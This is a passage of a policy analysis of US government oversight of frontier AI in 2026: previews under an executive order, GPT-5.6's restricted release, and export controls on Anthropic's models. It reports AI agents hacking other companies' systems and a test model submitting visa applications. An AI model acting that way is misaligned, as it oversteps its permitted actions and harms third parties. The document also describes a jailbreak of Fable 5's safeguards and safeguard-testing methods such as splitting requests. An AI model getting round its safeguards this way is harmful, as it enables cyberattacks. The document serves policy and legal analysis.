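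The need to check test results is greater if governments act on them. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names no sources for this. If it is right, a formally voluntary test is already affecting which models reach the public, and outsiders cannot tell whether the scores justified those decisions.

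### Who can run the tests

VandeHei also writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to attack-test the top models. The NSA has more hackers than any civilian agency and employs tens of thousands of people at its headquarters. But CAISI's published work shows that a much smaller civilian body can run serious cyber tests, at least when it works with AISI.

Funding is also uncertain. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would get or which organisations should do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department, partly because it can compete with industry for staff in ways an ordinary government office cannot.

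Extra staff would matter most when time is short. Staff have to build new tasks when the old ones become too easy for models, watch the agents while they run, and read long transcripts for signs of cheating. AISI warns that faster release cycles may leave outside evaluators too little time for this checking.

### A test of the model is not a test of its safeguards

CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' external safeguards for the comparison with Kimi K3. That was the right choice for measuring capability, since a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have done the task. The resulting score shows what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or getting past every filter, but not how hard it would be to get past the filters.

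Two models with the same score can therefore pose quite different risks. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview each solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had found the two performed similarly on a range of cyber benchmarks. Yet OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 widely with safeguards, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

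Testing safeguards is separate from measuring capability. The tester leaves the filters on, tries to get forbidden help by rephrasing requests or splitting them into harmless-looking parts, and records how much effort each success takes. Section 3(a) calls only for a measure of cyber capability. The jailbreak that led to the June export controls was a failure of safeguards, so a perfect score from the classified test would not have settled that dispute. The capability score matters far more for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. Users did not need to do so with Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits during the tests.

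## Government previews and approval of early users in the United States

Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 describes how an AI developer can show a powerful model to the US government before other outsiders use it, then choose the first outside users together with officials. The order calls this a voluntary framework and gave agencies 60 days to design it. Before they finished, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and reportedly approved the model's first customers one at a time. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States had begun to license AI models without passing a licensing law.

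### The three steps of section 3(b)

The process begins when a developer asks whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director answers on the basis of classified benchmarks. The order does not require the developer to ask.

If the model is covered, the company may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Under the text published in the Federal Register, this period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports have often described it as 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. For example, a company that plans to admit its first partners on 1 March and open general sales on 1 April could give the government access from 30 January, two months before the public gets the model.

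The White House abandoned an earlier draft, from May, that had a 90-day window. Ninety days is long enough for an AI company to release another model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and had released Mythos 5 by 12 June, 66 days later.

The government's access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. These matter to companies because an official who leaked the weights of an unreleased model could destroy much of its commercial value. Limits on use could also stop an intelligence agency from using a preview for hacking. But the order leaves the terms to the framework and does not specify whether the government gets hosted access or a copy of the weights, or whether the company's filters stay on.

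In the last step, the company and the government "collaborate" to select the trusted partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models, so the drafters apparently weren't thinking only of large technology companies. But the order gives no criteria for choosing among candidates and no rule for resolving disagreements between the company and the officials.

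Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. The clause limits only this section, so agencies keep their powers under other laws. Section 3(b) does not require officials to approve a general release, and it gives them no power to make a company delay one or fix a fault. Going by the text, a company that has given its preview and agreed on its partners can sell the model to the public whenever it likes.

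### GPT-5.6 and its first twenty customers

Before the order existed, the White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to widen Project Glasswing. The June expansion was nevertheless larger than that plan. Either the White House had dropped its objection or the company went ahead despite it, so officials do not seem to have had a lasting veto at that stage.

Their position became much stronger on 12 June, with the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Twelve days later, according to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would at first go only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. He reportedly called this the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. Two White House offices made the request: the Office of the National Cyber Director and the office that advises the president on science and technology. According to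 Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

About 20 companies, which OpenAI did not name, got access on 26 June. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's public announcement said the companies' participation "has been shared with the government", which suggests a much smaller government role than approving each customer. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman was explaining to staff why a product they had built was not going on general sale.

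The request also seems to have been broader than the risk justified. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and the limit applied to all of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sol was the most powerful, and OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Two models with similar overall performance may still differ in hacking ability. But if officials were worried about Sol's hacking ability, it is hard to see why they needed to hold back Luna, the cheapest version.

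OpenAI complied but objected to the precedent. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting this kind of process to become the "long-term default". Altman wrote on social media that the limited preview was "bad news" and had replaced a planned open launch. OpenAI considered Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but said one of its own reasons for a phased release was that the model might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools.

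*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted twelve days. None of this followed the procedure in section 3(b), because the agencies had not yet designed the framework. OpenAI waited for officials to clear the general release, although the order does not assign that job to any official.

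### Who chooses the recipients

In mid-July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that officials were now dictating which organisations received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak reportedly needed government approval. Constantin (2026) summarised the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* and linked the change to Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software repairs.

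The White House replied that participation was voluntary. That could be true even if CNBC's sources were right, since a company might join the scheme voluntarily and then have officials pick its customers.

Anthropic's October rules give the government a role in reviewing applications for the top tier, which confirms part of the CNBC account. However, OpenAI had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in Daybreak by September, probably too many for White House staff to vet individually, as they reportedly did with the first customers for GPT-5.6. The government therefore seems to have the most influence over the newest models and the most dangerous abilities, and may have little over ordinary defensive work.

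### A framework that only participants can read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed open questions including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to countries such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

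The secrecy is hardest on developers outside the scheme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can ask officials what the rules mean, but a start-up training its first powerful model cannot find out in advance whether to budget for a month's delay. A month of paying for staff and computers without any sales hurts a small firm far more than it hurts Google. An expensive or unpredictable review could therefore protect incumbents, even if nobody intended it to.

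Customers have a similar problem. Twenty companies could build products on GPT-5.6 for twelve days while their competitors could not, and no criteria for early access had been published.

Developers of open-weight models are apparently exempt, which spares them a delay. But they have only press reports to confirm this, and the government could change the unpublished rule without announcing it.

The process would also work poorly for open-weight models. If officials extended the review to them, deciding whether to publish the weights would matter far more than choosing early partners, because nobody can withdraw weights after publication.

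### Testing the claim of de facto licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the framework amounts to licensing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that sets the standards for a product, decides who may have it early and decides when its maker may sell it has the functional equivalent of a licensing system.
2. The Trump administration now does all of this for frontier AI models.
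3. Companies cannot really refuse, because the June export controls on Anthropic showed them what the government might do if they did.
4. The framework is therefore voluntary in name only, even though no single step creates a licensing system.

The definition in the first premise is reasonable, but the second premise is only partly right. The NSA's threshold only determines which models are eligible for a preview, and the order does not set a standard that models must meet before they go on sale. The unpublished framework may contain such a standard, but outsiders cannot show that it does. Conner has much better evidence on early access, since Altman's memo and Anthropic's rules both describe the government taking part in choosing early users.

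The evidence that officials decide when a company may sell its model comes mainly from GPT-5.6. Conner writes that the July clearance formalised the practice of government approval, but that claim seems too strong to rest on one decision about one company's model. The evidence would be much stronger if VandeHei's unsourced account of other models that the administration rejected is right.

The third premise, about refusal, is the hardest to test. Conner considers it certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment, and the timing makes this likely. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This is weak evidence against Conner, because a company that feared retaliation would also have reason to call its cooperation voluntary. However, the government put Anthropic under export control because of a dispute about a jailbreak,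 not because it refused a preview. Conner's argument would look much weaker if a company declined a request like the one to OpenAI, released its model and suffered no consequences.

The administration's defence is that participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) supports this only in the narrow legal sense that the order creates no licensing power. Conner's claim is about how officials and companies behave, which a disclaimer in the order cannot settle. OpenAI also could not have relied on section 3(c) in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights. Courts sometimes treat an official's informal threat as unlawful coercion, but OpenAI would have to show that there was a threat.

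The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, makes a similar argument from the right. Its author had held at the signing that the order really established an involuntary preapproval regime, and considered this proven by the removal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. Conner puts more weight on the export controls, arguing that they turned a voluntary framework into something more consequential. Conner's account fits the events better, because the order gave officials no way to compel a company, whereas the letter to Anthropic had just demonstrated one.

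"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to sell the model to the public, officials asked it to wait, and it waited until they agreed. It is much less clear whether the term fits every covered model. The term can also mislead, because a licensing law would normally give a company a published test, a deadline and a way to appeal. A law would also bind a company willing to defy the White House, which a request does not.

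Conner worries about what a president could do with this discretion. In one hypothetical case, the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. In another, it delays one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested.

OpenAI's treatment does not look like simple favouritism. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave a combined $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. The administration held back the company's model anyway. But outsiders could not easily detect favouritism if it occurred, because they can't see the rules or the reasons for decisions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts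 Democrat, made much the same complaint in June about appointees deciding "who's in and who's out".

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Conner wants the government to keep that power, but asks Congress to attach conditions, such as mandatory disclosure and court review.

### Later models and the September accord

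OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The order does not require anyone to announce a preview, so it is unclear from the launches alone whether the government had access to these models for up to 30 days beforehand. CAISI may well have tested some of them under its own agreements with the companies. Those agreements let it see early versions from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But a CAISI test need not involve the NSA's threshold or give officials any influence over the choice of customers.

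By the autumn, the White House was also dealing with reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their own AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Vetting customers does little to prevent this, because the developer itself is running the model.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour and to give its oversight staff enough authority to act. An independent auditor would assess whether these controls worked, and a committee of the company's board would review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

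The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law, but Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump promised the same day not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI development. They also found that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, given that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved.

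The published commitments do not cover government previews, the choice of early users or release dates. An auditor could in principle also check a company's customer vetting, which would provide an outside view that section 3(b) lacks. But the accord mainly addresses models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so an auditor could fulfil it without checking who the customers are.

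### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) traced this instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

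The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science and technology advisers, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models.

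One of the vice chairs, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. These warnings could directly affect access, because the June export controls followed a jailbreak. A company that promptly reports a jailbreak may give officials a reason to restrict its model, so it will want to know how they plan to use the information.

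The task force's leaders warned that late reports and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). As with the June request to OpenAI, companies have to guess what would happen if they refused.

On 3 December, the task force and the six companies set a schedule for carrying out the accord, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is due to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

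The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Since each company hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards, the public will learn little from a favourable first report unless the company also publishes what it asked the auditor to check.

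## Export controls on AI models

The White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which the company could in theory have refused to do, but Anthropic had no such choice about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter of 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access to the two models without a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The US government had restricted exports of AI hardware for years, but this was the first time it had used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). No court ruled on whether the controls were lawful.

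### How the system works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to regulate exports, onward shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. The act lets BIS change these rules without first asking for public comment, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

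The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop or use a covered item. An exporter normally starts with the control list. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number, and the exporter checks whether items with that code need a licence for the buyer's country. Most everyday products have no entry of their own and usually go abroad without a licence. BIS can still require one under Part 744 of the regulations because of who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to do with the item.

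An "is informed" letter is the quickest way to apply Part 744. BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated item or transaction, and the requirement takes effect at once. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters named specific buyers, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented.

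An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an engineer from India reads controlled blueprints in a Texas office, US law treats this as an export to India. Releasing technology or source code in this way to a "foreign person", a term that excludes American citizens and permanent residents, is called a deemed export. AI companies employ many foreign persons, so a deemed-export rule for models affects their research teams as well as their customers.

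### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has put model weights on the control list only once. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The rule banned companies from sending these weights to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. In most of the rest of the world, only companies headquartered in a group of close allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that open-weight models were exempt. The rule restricted where the weights could go, but a person in Brazil could still have used a listed model over the internet.

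Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, so companies had to decide for themselves how much risk they ran by not complying. BIS sent a draft final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

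The entry for model weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, although nobody was enforcing it. Legal commentary at the time often treated it as if it had already been removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and the control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

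### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. By Friday, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

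The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The same article reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Anthropic therefore had some chance to respond, but perhaps only a few hours.

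Lutnick's letter arrived that evening. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg found that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Americans could lawfully keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its customers were American. The company had turned both models off for everyone by midnight.

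The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a service like this could not comply with a nationality rule. Customers do not state their nationality when they register, and cheap software hides their location. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government knew this and wanted the model off the market for Americans too. Some evidence supports that claim. Officials had first asked for a pause in the release, which would have affected everyone. One of them also said the models had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). If that was the plan, the controls were mainly meant to give the government time to secure its systems, rather than to restrict users by nationality.

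On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, what tests they had relied on, and what the company had to do to get the controls lifted (Members of Congress, 2026). The members wanted answers by 26 June.

That day, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, but left those on Fable 5 in place. A second letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Approving organisations together with their staff avoided the problem of checking each user's nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to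 change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

This order of events is odd if the jailbreak was the main concern. Amazon had got around the safeguards on Fable 5, but the model with fewer safeguards returned first. A second concern may help explain this. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners whose links to China were too close, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of approved American organisations would address that concern much better than it would address a jailbreak. But *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautions that reports of a China-linked group with access to Mythos rested on a single source, and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

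The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Much of this resembles what Executive Order 14409 asks companies to do voluntarily. Anthropic presented the promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, but it negotiated them while it still needed the department's permission to sell its best product.

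### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The government has not published evidence for this.

Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then reported trying the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, Chinese users without access to Fable 5 could still have used a Chinese model to do everything in Amazon's report.

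Anthropic chose these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also don't show whether someone could have used the same bypass to get more harmful material out of Fable 5. Anthropic says it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. It also says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported that view accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers had a much better opinion of the safeguards than the letter suggests.

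The fix was a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so some of the burden fell on defenders.

Hoefer distinguishes two theories of control that help to explain why the sides failed to address each other's arguments. Under an incremental-risk theory, the government asks whether a model gives adversaries something they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good defence against controls based on this theory. Under a capability-based theory, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control even if other models have it too. The comparison is then irrelevant, but officials would also have had to control GPT-5.5, which they reportedly had no plans to do.

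The model underlying Fable 5 was far more capable than the others, so officials could have made a stronger case by arguing that any flaw in its filters raised concerns about what a larger flaw might expose. This would explain why they singled out Fable 5 for a bypass that produced ordinary results, but it would not justify a worldwide shutdown without some evidence that a larger flaw existed. According to Anthropic, nobody had found one.

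The trouble arose partly because companies and officials had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily someone could learn the technique. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The government has not published its own scale or said what score would lead to a licence requirement.

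### Testing the legal theory

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a rule on military-intelligence uses of American exports, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the 2018 act's provision on emerging technology. On 15 June, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, had called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter became public, found the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

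**Is the model a controlled item?** BIS can probably control the weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard essay agrees that access to them is probably a release of technology. No entry on the control list clearly covered use of a hosted model, so an ordinary list-based control would have failed. But Part 744 lets BIS restrict items because of how someone might use them, even if the list has no entry for them. Commerce therefore has the stronger argument on this question, at least for the weights.

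The regulations exclude published software, meaning software that its maker has widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay describes this exception as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. The exception would fit an open-weight model well. It fits Fable 5 less well because Anthropic had offered the model to the public as a service without releasing the software, and it hardly fits Mythos 5 because only selected partners could use that model.

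The exception puts Commerce in an awkward position, however. If each reply from Fable 5 transfers the model, then Anthropic had transferred it to anyone who signed up, which closely resembles wide dissemination. The exception would not apply if replies do not transfer the model, but then Anthropic was not exporting it either.

The government's case is weakest in treating a prompt and reply as a "release." A release has to reveal the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

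BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing cloud computing was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It has also said that a company can host software on an American server and let foreigners use it without exporting anything, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

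Commerce could reply that models are different because distillation may turn access to the service into slow access to the technology. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the chance of reconstruction does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chat one.

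The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. A foreign user of Fable 5 does not receive the model's object code, though. For users abroad, the bureau's own position on hosted software is the better argument.

BIS has since given more evidence of its view in a November rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in overseas data centres. The rule required a licence for sending chips to data centres that will supply those companies with large amounts of computing, but did not declare the renting itself to be an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

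Section 744.22, one of the provisions cited for the ban on all foreign nationals, covers military-intelligence uses by users from a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A Canadian who writes legal software does not fit that description. Nationality was also a poor proxy for the risk of diversion. Commerce could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer might sign up with a Canadian address and that Anthropic could not tell the difference, but the same officer could pose as an American or pay one to pass on the answers, and the letter did nothing to stop either. The letter did not give the facts behind any finding of an unacceptable military-intelligence risk, so the members of Congress asked Lutnick for them.

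Section 4817(b)(1) fits a worldwide control somewhat better because it allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security and focuses on the technology rather than a particular military user. However, the members of Congress read the next paragraph of the act as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging, and they asked whether the department had skipped these steps. The bureau's general freedom to make rules without public comment does not obviously excuse it from this more specific process. The provision also covers only exports, and it does not make a chat with a model an export.

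Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model, and finds it "far from clear" that access is an export. They disagree mainly about the answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use covered items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some of a model's answers. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build. Answers that nobody has requested yet are also only potential access.

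The essay is right about the letter Lutnick sent. Rozenshtein's theory could support a narrower letter, such as one requiring a licence before a company gives foreign users working code for specified kinds of attack. The quality of Anthropic's filters would then matter legally as well as politically, because a good filter would be a way to comply.

### Four cases

The same rules give quite different answers depending on what a foreign person receives.

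| Case | Is it an export? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign employee in California handles the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | Whether weights are legally "technology" |
| A foreign user sends a prompt and gets an ordinary reply | Probably not | Whether distillation makes access a release |
| Someone copies the weights to a server abroad | Yes, unless the weights are already public | Whether the copy needs a licence |
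| A model's answer to a foreign user contains attack code | Possibly | Whether the code, or the information in it, is a controlled item |

The removal of entry 4E091 in November made it slightly less clear whether the deemed-export rule covers an employee's access to model weights. The letter E in that entry marked weights as technology, which the rule covers. A company could now argue that weights, as a file of numbers run by a computer, are more like object code, which the rule excludes. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat weights as technology, and a court would probably agree, but the regulations no longer settle the point. An employee who only chats with the model at work is in the same position as any other user.

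Controlling access by foreign employees could also backfire. Rozenshtein warns that it might bar some of the researchers needed to repair the model and, over time, would make it very hard for American companies to hire foreign talent. The department apparently saw the problem, because its second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, although only for Mythos 5.

If Anthropic copied its weights to a data centre in Ireland, that would be an export. Because weights no longer have an entry on the control list, the company would apparently need a licence only if another rule applied, such as an end-use rule, an embargo or a new letter. A thief who sent the weights abroad would also be exporting them but would probably ignore licensing rules, so the company's security matters much more than export law for preventing theft.

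The details matter most for attack code. Most answers about software flaws would not contain anything controlled. If an answer did contain controlled source code, sending it to a foreign user in Berlin would be an export, just as if a programmer had emailed it. Giving the same source code to a foreign student in Boston would be a deemed export. The deemed-export rule would not apply if the model gave the student only a finished program in object code, even though the program might be more immediately useful for an attack. An American who received the code and forwarded it to Berlin would be the exporter.

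### A lawsuit and a bill

The courts had one chance to decide these questions, in a lawsuit brought by Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose. The company builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on top of Anthropic's models, and its software team includes Canadians working from Canada. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on 23 June, without Anthropic as a party. It asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

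Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no existing control classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. The second argument is correct, but the department relied on Part 744, which doesn't require a classification. Legion would have done better to argue that its Canadian developers never received the model.

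Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the judge never had to decide it, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice dated 31 July from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". A short control is hard to challenge because the government can lift it before a court rules on the merits.

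Congress could settle the main legal doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use, over a network, of items under American jurisdiction. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with only Republicans opposed, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to act. One chamber's vote does not bind a court, but this one is awkward for Commerce because Lutnick claimed five months later to have the power the bill would grant.

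The act would make it much easier to require a licence for a prompt and reply, but BIS would still have to write the rules or send a letter to impose that requirement. The department would also still need a reason to apply the same restrictions to a Canadian programmer as to a Chinese intelligence officer. Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the Senate received the bill on 13 January and referred it to its Banking Committee. There is no sign that it has advanced since, and it will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

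## Emergency, procurement and antitrust powers

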